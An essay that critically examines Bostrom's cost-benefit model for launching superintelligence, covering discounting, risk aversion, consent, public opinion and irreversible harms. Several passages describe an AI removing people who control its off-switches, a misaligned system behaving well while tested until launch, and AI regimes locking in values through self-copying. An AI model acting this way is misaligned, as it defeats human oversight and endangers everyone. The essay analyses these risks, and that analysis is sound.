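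So with safety progress of 10% a year, Bostrom's finding that the best delays are usually modest depends a good deal on a simplification. When that is corrected, his case for launching eventually still holds, as does his case for launching at once if the risk is already as low as 5%.

Bostrom also cites a simpler model by Damon Binder, in which humanity waits as long as the yearly percentage increase in its chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk is 0.1% a year and the danger of launching falls by 10% a year, humanity waits until the danger is down to about 1%. This is far below Bostrom's 19% because Binder's model doesn't count ordinary deaths against waiting.

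### Impatience

Bostrom's 97% threshold treats a year of life in the year 3000 as worth just as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years people have now shrink to the equivalent of 18 present years, while 1,400 years shrink to 33. A life 35 times as long becomes less than twice as valuable. The threshold for launching now rather than never is then

1 − (m1 + 0.03) / (m0 + 0.03)

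which comes to about 44%. If life after launch were also twice as good, it would be 72%. At a discount rate of 1.5% and with no change in quality, the threshold is 61%, and at 5% it is 32%.

These thresholds agree with Bostrom's tables. When he assumes 3% discounting and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%. If life would be twice as good afterwards, launching is still best at 50% but not at 80%.

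The threshold also depends on how deaths are spread over time. A person certain to live exactly 40 more years would value them at 23 present years, because she has no chance of dying early, as she does in a model where she might die at any time. Her threshold would be 28% rather than 44%.

Discounting can also lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. These examples assume an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year. If life after launch would be longer but no better, the best wait grows from 9.4 years with no discounting to 11.3 years at a 3% discount rate and 12.5 at 5%, because most of the extra years are so far ahead that an impatient person hardly counts them. If life would be twice as good, the best wait falls from 7.7 years at a 1.5% discount rate to 5.7 at 5%, because the improvement would start on launch day and an impatient person wants it sooner.

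The prospect of a better life after superintelligence justifies only a limited reduction in the wait. If people discount the future by 3% a year and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, nobody should launch at a risk of death above 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. A better future also makes it more important to survive the launch, and above 34%, a year of safety work improves a person's prospects by more than the year's deaths and discounting reduce them.

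In the working paper, Bostrom writes that life expectancy is clearly higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, even for people who are very pessimistic about AI. The forum version uses "plausible" instead of "clear", and the weaker word fits his tables better. Under them, someone who discounts at 3%, expects no improvement in quality of life and thinks the risk will stay at 50% should refuse to launch, and some pessimists put the risk higher.

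### Is the thousandth year worth as much as the fortieth?

Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. The flip would leave their life expectancy unchanged, so those who refuse must value extra years less when they already have many.

He models this by making the value of a life of x years proportional to x^(1−γ). When γ is 0, every year counts the same. When it is higher, each extra year adds less than the one before. The now-or-never threshold becomes

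1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

Bostrom's main value for γ is 0.26, which he takes from health economists' studies of how people value different lengths of life. With that value, the highest acceptable risk of death is 93%. It falls to 83% when γ is 0.5 and to 30% when γ is 0.9. When γ is 1 or more, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk would be acceptable.

A reader can work out her own γ by deciding how large a risk of immediate death she would take to double her remaining years. If her γ is 0.26, she should accept a risk of up to 40%. That is only slightly less reckless than the coin flip, and few healthy people would probably agree to it. If she would accept at most 10%, her γ is about 0.85, and her threshold for launching superintelligence is 42%. With a γ of 0.9, she would accept a 7% risk to double her remaining years.

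Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results. But the highest γ he tries is 0.35, for which the undiscounted threshold is still 90%. The studies behind these values provide little evidence about how people would value a thousandth year of life, because nobody has ever had to do so. I would not put much weight on any particular γ for lives this long, but a person who finds the coin flip obviously crazy has reason to use a higher one than Bostrom does.

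His tables that combine 3% discounting, a doubled quality of life and a γ of 0.26 give results fairly close to the simple model's. With 10% safety progress and an initial risk of 50%, people should wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 21%. If the initial risk is 20%, they should wait 1.1 years and launch at 18%.

### Why longer life justifies more risk than greater wealth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) posed a similar problem in which AI mainly makes people richer. In his basic model, a society chooses how many years to run AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

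To compare the two, Jones needs a dollar value for a life, which American policymakers put at around $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. Society should therefore keep the AI running for now.

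As people get richer, another 10% of consumption benefits them less, while being alive to enjoy what they have is worth more. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss from the 1% risk is as large as the gain from the 10% growth, and society should switch the AI off.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number also called γ, which here applies to consumption, not years of life. When this γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises from six times consumption to ten times only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance that AI has killed everyone is 33%.

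When γ is 2, each doubling of wealth adds half as much wellbeing as the last. Even unlimited wealth would then make life only a sixth better than it is today, and nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death for it. The acceptable risk is lower still because people would also get richer without AI, though more slowly. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) treats the danger as a one-off gamble and puts the highest acceptable risk at 33% with log utility, but at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3.

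This result changes if AI also halves death rates. Jones finds that even people with a γ of 3 should then accept a risk of about 25%. Extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, but extra years of life let them go on enjoying what they already have. A person who wants to stay alive cares about her total chance of death, and has no particular reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying because of AI.

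Bostrom's formula with discounting gives the same answer for some reasonable numbers. If the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5% a year and people discount at 1%, the threshold is 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25%. In both models, which are quite different, health could justify a much larger gamble than wealth could, but only if mortality falls a lot. An AI that made everyone rich but left death rates unchanged would justify almost no risk, except to people for whom extra money hardly loses its value as they get richer.

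*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person per year. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he tries, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

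For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. The weak point is that nobody knows whether another $100 billion of research would halve the risk or barely change it. A few thousand specialists also could not usefully spend that much next year.

These estimates fit with Bostrom's argument better than it may seem. If people have 1,400 years to gain, each percentage point of catastrophe probability reduces their expected life by 14 years, compared with less than five months if they have only 40 years to lose. A larger potential gain makes a given risk more acceptable, but it also makes reducing the risk first more worthwhile.

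### What the models leave out

The table below shows the results of changing one or two of Bostrom's assumptions at a time. The first two results are in his paper. The rest come from putting other numbers into his formulas or from adding a term to them.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk, now or never |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, certain and immediate | 97% |
| Only 20 extra years | 33% |
| Rejuvenation takes 20 years to arrive | 95% |
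| Rejuvenation takes 20 years, 3% discounting | 21% |
| One chance in ten that rejuvenation works | 77% |
| One chance in ten, 3% discounting | 7% |
| Only 20 extra years, 3% discounting | 15% |
| A further 1% risk of catastrophe every year after launch | 57% |
| Failure as bad as success is good | 49% |

Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation works and that everyone has it on launch day. The record of clinical trials and HIV treatment suggests that it would take years to develop and longer to reach most people. For someone who doesn't discount future years of life, a 20-year delay lowers the highest acceptable risk of death by only two percentage points, and even a one-in-ten chance of rejuvenation would justify a 77% risk. For someone who discounts at 3%, a one-in-ten chance lowers the threshold from 44% to 7%.

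Someone who counts every future year equally will accept almost any danger for a small chance of an enormous gain. Even if the chance of 1,400 years of life were only 1%, the undiscounted formula would allow a 25% risk of killing everyone. I read this mostly as a reason not to trust that formula when the gain is so uncertain, though one can also read it as showing how much is at stake.

He also treats the launch as a single event, after which the danger is over. He acknowledges that companies could instead release more capable systems bit by bit, but he thinks the same trade-offs would apply. Some of them would, though a gradual process might leave a risk that returns every year, as in Jones's basic model. An AI that behaved well at first might fail later, or somebody might build a worse one. A 1% risk of catastrophe each year would cut the life expectancy of 1,400 years to 93. At about 2.4%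 a year, people would be no better off than they are now.

The timing rule also requires a known rate of safety progress. The probability of catastrophe is itself a judgement, so nobody can measure how fast it is falling. This is a serious gap because raising the rate from 1% to 50% a year lowers the right level of risk at launch from 69% to 3%. Researchers could also be wrong in a way the model rules out, for example if safety methods improved every year but more capable systems became dangerous faster.

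In one version of Bostrom's model, the initial risk is uncertain and equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test whenever safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would have an 80% chance of passing a test, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, though repeated failures are informative. People decide whether to launch after seeing the results instead of fixing a date beforehand.

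In one of his scenarios, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety research continues to make faster progress, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because it is no longer worth holding back systems that keep passing. The overall gain in value is under 4% in every scenario, which Bostrom attributes partly to his tests being infrequent and insensitive. Real tests could be more useful than his, and they would also guide safety work. But his pass rates don't account for the possibility that a misaligned system could recognise that it was being tested and behave well until launch, which could make real tests less useful.

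Finally, the worst outcome in these models is that everyone dies, which counts as zero years, but some futures could be worse than that. If failure meant 1,400 years of misery as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the threshold would halve, from 97% to 49%, or from 44% to 22% with 3% discounting. Longer life would then be part of the danger, because the same medicine could prolong suffering for centuries.

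Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If many people would survive, he argues, the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect survivors. A superintelligence that wanted what people produce would gain more by taking a share every year than by destroying the producers, much as a ruler who plans to stay in power avoids ruining his taxpayers. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival one, and the AI cares little about the future.

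The argument depends on people making something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Tyrants have relied on their subjects in this way, but a superintelligence with its own factories and robots may not need to. Survival as a taxed population would also be much worse than the 1,400 healthy years in Bostrom's formula. If the formula included this outcome, its result would depend on how good someone judged such a life to be.

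Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's forum post, objected that quality-adjusted years leave out much of what people care about, such as living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, and that most people already don't understand how most technology works. That is a fair answer about understanding, but it doesn't address people's wish to have a say in what happens.

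## Whose interests count, and who may accept the risk?

Bostrom's thresholds are based only on the remaining years of people alive now. His formulas leave out the people who would never be born if superintelligence killed everyone. They also treat 8 billion people as one average person with 40 years left, although a healthy student and her dying grandfather have very different reasons to hurry. The formulas can be used to compare gambles, but they don't cover who may take one on everyone's behalf.

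### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, we judge a choice by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, we also count people whose existence depends on the choice.

Bostrom himself made the best-known impersonal argument about technological delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers how many people could live if civilisation spread through space. The number is so large that even a short delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses only a minute fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If the usable future is a billion years long, waiting ten million years loses 1% of it, and lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains about as much. A utilitarian who counts possible people should therefore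 accept almost any delay that makes extinction slightly less likely.

The argument doesn't depend on space travel. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) recounts Carl Sagan's calculation that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if our species lasted another ten million years, over 60,000 times the number alive today. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.002 percentage points would save ten billion of those lives on average, which is more than the present population.

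Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, rejects this kind of reasoning because it gives almost no weight to the people alive today. He argues that during a delay real people would die waiting for cures, including the parents of those calling for it. He admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. He thinks faster AI is the better personal choice for someone who puts the chance of extinction below about 15%, but he accepts that delay makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is likely.

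Barnett also says that most people are not longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. He points to falling birth rates, people's impatience with their own money, and carbon emissions that keep rising after decades of debate. Bostrom similarly claimed that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted his paper, replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He also thinks almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such long-term concerns than on comforts for present voters, and leave their successors large debts.

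Both can be right, because people can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. Falling birth rates are weak evidence that they don't care, since a couple can stop at one child and be horrified by the thought that no more children will ever be born.

The best evidence Barnett cites is *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), a survey of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. The survey used a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit between no catastrophe, one that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was by far the greater loss, because extinction also removes all later generations. Participants wanted extinction prevented, but generally did not see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster from which humanity could recover.

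That supports Barnett, up to a point. More participants sided with Parfit when Schubert and colleagues prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and participants found extinction uniquely bad if it meant losing a utopian future. People who expect superintelligence to bring wonderful lives expect that kind of future. So people's first reactions support Barnett, but their views after considering what would be lost support his opponents.

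### Extinction, and replacement by AI

Torres distinguishes the process of dying out from the lasting absence of people afterwards, either of which could make extinction bad. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible for an AI to violently kill 8 billion people. They disagree about how much worse, if at all, the lasting absence would make it.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, the absence of people after extinction adds nothing to how bad extinction is. If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last people died peacefully, nothing bad would have happened on these views. On further-loss views, the absence is a separate and perhaps much greater evil. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Others mourn the art, science and friendship that would disappear, or the projects that earlier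 generations left for later ones to finish. Pro-extinctionists think the absence would be an improvement, though most of them, including the philosopher David Benatar, reject killing anyone to achieve it.

Torres holds an equivalence view and doubts predictions that AI will kill everyone, but still sees strong reasons to prevent extinction, because it would involve immense suffering and an immense number of early deaths. The victims would also lack the consolation, which people in other disasters have, that life will go on for somebody. So a person who gives no weight to future generations can still want strict precautions. But she has to weigh the deaths from a failed launch against the deaths from disease during a delay, whereas for Sidgwick the deaths from disease would hardly affect the decision.

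Barnett points out that an AI that killed humanity, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation of its own. If its members were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian who ignores species ought to count their lives. *Astronomical Waste* would then give no automatic reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. Torres notes that some definitions of humanity would even include a superintelligence that replaced us. Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", for example, so two people who agree that humanity must survive may want quite different futures.

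Nobody knows whether such an AI would be conscious, or what it would want. Barnett treats this uncertainty as symmetrical: a world run by AI could as easily be better than ours as worse. That seems too generous to an AI that had just killed 8 billion people, since the killing would be evidence of how it treats other minds. Barnett agrees that the killing would be a disaster for everyone who died, which is the loss Bostrom tries to measure in his paper.

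### Three objections to counting life years

Kulveit complains that quality-adjusted years leave out much of what people want. People want to understand the world, but they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that love for children and grandchildren favours delay, but love for parents and grandparents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He leaves the wish for humanity to survive to a separate, impersonal analysis that he has not written.

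But people alive now have that wish. If a woman of 50 wants humanity to continue after her, and if welfare consists in getting what one wants, extinction would be bad for her beyond the years of life she would lose. Kulveit's objection therefore doesn't depend on counting future people. It is also doubtful that family feeling cancels out, since many parents would take a much greater risk for a child than they would want the child to take for them.

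A commenter on Bostrom's post calculated how a modest concern for later generations would change the best launch date. The calculation assumes that the risk starts at 20% and that safety work cuts it by 10% a year. A purely self-interested person does best to wait eight months, which gives her an expected 1,120 years of life. If she would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, she should wait 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%, and she could still expect 1,008 years. Moving the launch a few years from her best date barely changes her life expectancy, so even a weak preference for humanity's survival can add a decade to the wait.

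Habryka's main objection is that earlier generations, reasoning in the same way, would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. Suppose people in 1500 had 30 years left on average, and an alchemist offered an elixir with a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 97% chance of killing them all. Taking it would have raised their life expectancy to 42 more years, but probably none of us would have been born.

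This objection works only if future people count, because in 1500 we were merely possible. Someone who strictly holds the person-affecting view can answer that we would have lost nothing, because we would never have existed. Another version is harder for them to dismiss because it concerns harm to people who are already alive. People have often been wrong about immortality. The first emperor of China, according to tradition, died after taking mercury to prolong his life. If a formula gives great weight to small chances of enormous lifespans, any generation that follows it and overrates its medicine will take terrible risks.

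Bostrom told Kulveit that he wasn't presenting the person-affecting view as correct, and that it may be one part of a more complicated morality. He replied to Habryka that philosophers commonly work out what a single view implies, and that voters and governments usually count even fewer people, since they care relatively little about foreigners. These are reasonable defences of writing the paper. Habryka's complaint about its wording is also reasonable, because the conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

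The third objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In his simplest model, a 10% risk of killing everyone is therefore exactly as bad as certainly killing 800 million randomly chosen people so that the rest can have long lives. Most people would find the second proposal monstrous, and the reader who raised this objection argues that if the two are equivalent, they should find the first monstrous too.

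That conclusion doesn't depend on future people. They matter for the further claim that the gamble is worse than the certain deaths. If 10% of people certainly die, the other 90% can have children and carry on, whereas the gamble might leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that his simplest model compares only life expectancy and doesn't show that a risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, even when the expected deaths are equal. Most people's moral judgments partly support this distinction. Most of us accept cars even though road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, but nobody would accept a transport system that required shooting that many people. However, a company that builds and launches a machine it thinks might kill everyone is doing more than letting technology advance.

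### The old, the young and the worst off

Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of death now and will carry a 7% risk in ten years. If it is launched now, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old in a rich country each have an 80% chance of surviving. The 20-year-old will almost certainly still be alive in ten years, so waiting raises her chance of being alive after the launch to about 92%. The 80-year-old has only about a 40% chance of living that long, so waiting lowers his chance to about 37%.

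Bostrom expects a similar split between the healthy and the sick, and between people who enjoy their lives and people who are poor or miserable. Someone in constant pain has less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right. He notes that these are claims about self-interest, not predictions about what anyone will say. An old man may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, or may think the risk is much higher than his neighbour does.

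One way to settle such conflicts is to add up everyone's gains and losses. Another is to give priority to the worse off, so that a benefit counts for more if it goes to someone who has less. This goes beyond the point that $100 is more useful to a poor person. In Bostrom's example, a rich woman who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home might benefit as much from $100 as a poor woman would. On the priority view, the money should still go to the poor woman.

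Bostrom argues that such priority favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor gain most from speed. He thinks people in poor countries have somewhat fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, so the poor also tend to have less time to wait. The effect of age depends on how we decide who is badly off. Giving extra weight to people with the fewest years left favours the old and an earlier launch, while giving it to those who have lived the fewest years so far favours the young and a later one.

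He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He says it seems wrong to give it to the 10-year-old merely because the child has lived less. A better measure is the total length of each life. In rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest expected lives, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. That again favours speed, though only moderately, and the pattern in poor countries is less clear.

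The argument from poverty has a serious gap. A failed launch would kill rich and poor alike, but a successful one would help the poor only once treatment reached them, and HIV treatment took years to do so. A farmer in Malawi might face the whole risk on launch day and get rejuvenation two decades after a banker in Zurich. If she is likely to die before then, giving her interests extra weight is a reason for caution, or for deciding before launch who will get the medicine.

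Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but more years add little once a person has had a full life. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to patients who have not yet had a normal lifespan. But if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be longer, while a full life under the full cup view would still be about 70 years.

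If a person has had a full life by 70, most of the 1,400 years are worth little. In a strict version, where years after 70 count for nothing, a healthy 30-year-old has 40 years to lose, and nearly all she can gain is a better life during those years. She could accept a risk of up to 50% if superintelligence made life twice as good, but only about 9% if it made life a tenth better. An 80-year-old would have nothing at stake. Priority would then go to the young, and Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would be significantly later.

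He replies that people confuse age with what usually comes with it. At 85, many people are ill, lonely and in pain, and have lost most of their friends, so another ten years may understandably have limited appeal. Rejuvenation would remove the illness, and friends and family could stay alive too. He asks why a year of healthy life should lose its value just because 70 others came before it.

He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep their time, and patients still alive a year later were even less willing to trade it. This is good evidence against the idea that the very old have had enough of life, but weak evidence about whether people would want a tenth century of it. Someone who badly wants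 another year at 85 might still want to stop at 150.

### What consent could mean

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent in his paper, and calls the omission elitist. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't demand that everyone agree, because that would amount to a permanent ban.

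*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver asking you and your two closest relatives whether he should try to jump the gap in a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Nobody sane would agree. As a guide to how much risk is worth taking, the story is unfair to Bostrom because the gain is so small. A person with 40 years left who takes a 1% risk of death loses about five months of expected life, here in exchange for five minutes. The story works better as a point about consent, since even this driver asks his passengers before risking their lives.

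In medicine, informed consent means that a patient has heard about the risks and the alternatives, understands them, and is free to refuse. Only part of this applies to superintelligence. People could hear what experts expect and why they disagree, including who stands to make money. They could also consent to dangers that nobody has measured, as volunteers do in the first human trial of a drug. But those volunteers can refuse. If 60% of the world voted to launch superintelligence, the other 40% would face the risks anyway. Children, who make up nearly a third of humanity, would have no vote. Häggström asks for something closer to democratic authorisation than to a patient's consent.

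Communities have authorised shared risks in several ways. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against switching on the completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. They had no vote on the reactors that later opened across the Czech border at Temelín. Before releasing genetically modified mosquitoes in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso in 2019, researchers obtained approval from the national regulator and agreement from the village as a whole, since individual villagers couldn't opt out of being near the insects.

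More often, elected governments set limits and leave regulators to apply them. British safety regulators regard a yearly chance of death of one in 10,000 as about the most that an industrial plant should impose on a member of the public. A 10% risk of extinction spread over ten years is about 1% a year, or a hundred times that limit. The comparison isn't decisive, because superintelligence might cure ageing and an industrial plant offers the public no comparable benefit. But it shows that Bostrom's thresholds are far above what governments allow when they treat a risk as imposed on the public rather than as part of a medical treatment.

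The obvious reply to Häggström is that nobody consented to delay either. Barnett argues that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine does harm, just as someone would who held a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient died. His critics answer that people have no right to a discovery nobody has made, and that a scientist who retires early hasn't killed the people her later work might have saved. Barnett is right that a ban differs from retirement, because it stops people who want to continue. But his surgeon endangers only the patient. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping the surgeon until they had agreed would seem easier to justify.

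The deaths during a delay still count. About 62 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would lose at most about that many lives, and only if the delayed treatments would have saved everyone. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average, not counting anyone unborn. Whether a delay would save more lives than it loses therefore depends mainly on how much safer each year of waiting makes the launch, which people can't determine by voting.

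A vote can settle which mistake people would rather risk. Häggström's rule favors waiting, because only a launch needs a solid majority. If "solid" meant 60%, a minority of 41% could keep everyone else from a treatment they wanted. Many constitutions also require more than a bare majority for amendments, on the grounds that some changes are too serious to make with less. But a person of 85 could reasonably object that he won't live until the next vote.

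Bostrom replied to Kulveit that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it, and that in practice the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate. That forecast is hard to dispute, but it also describes the situation Häggström is complaining about.

### What the public has said so far

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The requirement for public support resembles Häggström's condition, but does not specify which public would have to agree or by what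 margin.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans in the institute's polling think superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this result. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and the 64% includes both people who never want superintelligence built and people who would wait for proof of safety. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, while about 60% in polling that year supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Many supporters of a pause probably had other worries, such as jobs or misinformation.

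The 64% figure is evidence against the claim that Americans have agreed to a race, but it doesn't show what risk they would accept. Almost nothing is provably safe, and respondents can ask for proof without giving anything up, because the question mentions no downside to waiting. If a pollster asked whether the government should block a technology that might cure Alzheimer's, a majority could well say no. Häggström guesses that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI disaster would be worth the prospect of living to 1,000, even 1% would seem crazy to them. He may be right, but testing this would require a survey that puts the risk of death and the chance of a longer life in the same question and varies the numbers.

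Americans are also only about 4% of the world's people, and a worldwide majority would require more than 4 billion. Roussel and colleagues use a model of two rival states to address the common worry that China would continue developing superintelligence if the United States stopped. In the model, each state does better by pausing once it believes that losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough compared with losing the race. Public opinion might affect how governments compare those outcomes, but a government acting on its own voters' fears would still be deciding for people in other countries.

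Asking the world directly is difficult, but people have tried something similar. In 2021, 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world took part in a Global Assembly on climate change, spending several weeks questioning experts and drafting a declaration. A similar assembly could hear the medical forecasts alongside the estimates of catastrophe, and could include both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds. Its members would be much better informed than people answering a telephone poll, but they couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else.

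## Which harms could not be undone, and how much should that count?

A community can usually reverse a bad decision. After Austrians voted against starting the Zwentendorf nuclear reactor, they could have held a second referendum and started it. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to reverse the decision to build it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that almost any loss is permanent in one sense, because time only runs forwards. A translator cannot get back a year spent out of work, for example. Sunstein describes two meanings of "irreversible" that are more useful. Economists apply the word to choices that take away options people might want later. Environmental ethicists apply it to the loss of something distinctive that nothing else can replace.

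By the economists' standard, society can recover from most of the harms that people already blame on AI. A company can withdraw a bad product. Governments can tax those who profit from automation and support those who lose their jobs to it, though some of them may never work again. If an AI running a chemical plant makes a mistake that causes a fatal explosion, the deaths can't be undone, but investigators can find the fault before it destroys another plant. In each case there are still people who can notice the mistake and fix it.

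Extinction would leave no one alive. Under lock-in, people would survive but could no longer change the values, institutions or rulers they lived under. In the worst futures, enormous numbers of people would also live in lasting misery. A slow loss of human influence could lead to any of these.

### Extinction, lock-in and lasting suffering

An AI could kill people without hating them. Whatever its goal, it could usually achieve more with extra energy, land and computers, and with nobody able to switch it off. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips turns the Earth into them. People own the resources and control the switches, so a powerful AI whose goal gave no weight to their welfare would have two reasons to get them out of the way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence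 might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. AIs can also copy themselves, so they could come to outnumber people.

Lock-in would be new, because past regimes have always depended on people. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose a successor, Juan Carlos, who swore to uphold the regime's principles. Franco died in 1975, and three years later Spain had a democratic constitution.

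An AI with Franco's values would not have needed a successor. Its aims would be stored as data, which computers can copy exactly, so it could keep thousands of copies in different places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. Computers already repair damaged files in a similar way. When its hardware wore out, it could move to new machines. If copies of it also served as the police and the army, no human soldiers could refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. They add that a world government would have no rival states to bring it down. Medical success could make the problem worse, because Franco might still be in power if he had received the rejuvenation Bostrom hopes for.

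Well-meaning people could also lock in moral errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI trained in the 1960s, which would have absorbed moral errors that many people then accepted. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967 and in almost every American state throughout the decade. An AI that kept enforcing those laws would have been aligned with the values of many of its builders. Nobody knows which of today's ordinary opinions will look as bad in 60 years. If people also got most of their beliefs from AI systems, fewer of them might come to object to such errors.

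How long lock-in could last is much less certain. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he lists this among the weakest points of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Copying an AI's aims exactly doesn't guarantee that it will always behave the same way, because it will have to apply them to situations its makers never imagined. American judges, for example, have been finding new meanings in the same constitutional sentences for over two centuries. An AI that refused to learn might keep its values, but a rival could then overtake it. These are good reasons to doubt that lock-in would last a billion years, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would last 300 years, which would be permanent for anyone with a normal lifespan.

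Some futures could be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as one that could bring about severe suffering on a far larger scale than all the suffering in Earth's history. They begin by noting that people sometimes judge that they would be better off dead. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most thought that needing a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. These were mostly predictions about conditions the patients hadn't experienced, but some people in severe pain do choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

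Suffering on this scale would need a cause and something to keep it going. A ruler might threaten to torment his enemies and set up an AI to carry out the threat even if he changed his mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make irrevocable commitments possible, including commitments to retaliate. An AI might also create conscious digital minds for its own purposes and mistreat them, which Bostrom calls mindcrime. Such minds might be easy to copy, so there could be very many. Even if only 1% of a trillion minds suffered, that would be ten billion. Lock-in would then prevent anyone from stopping it.

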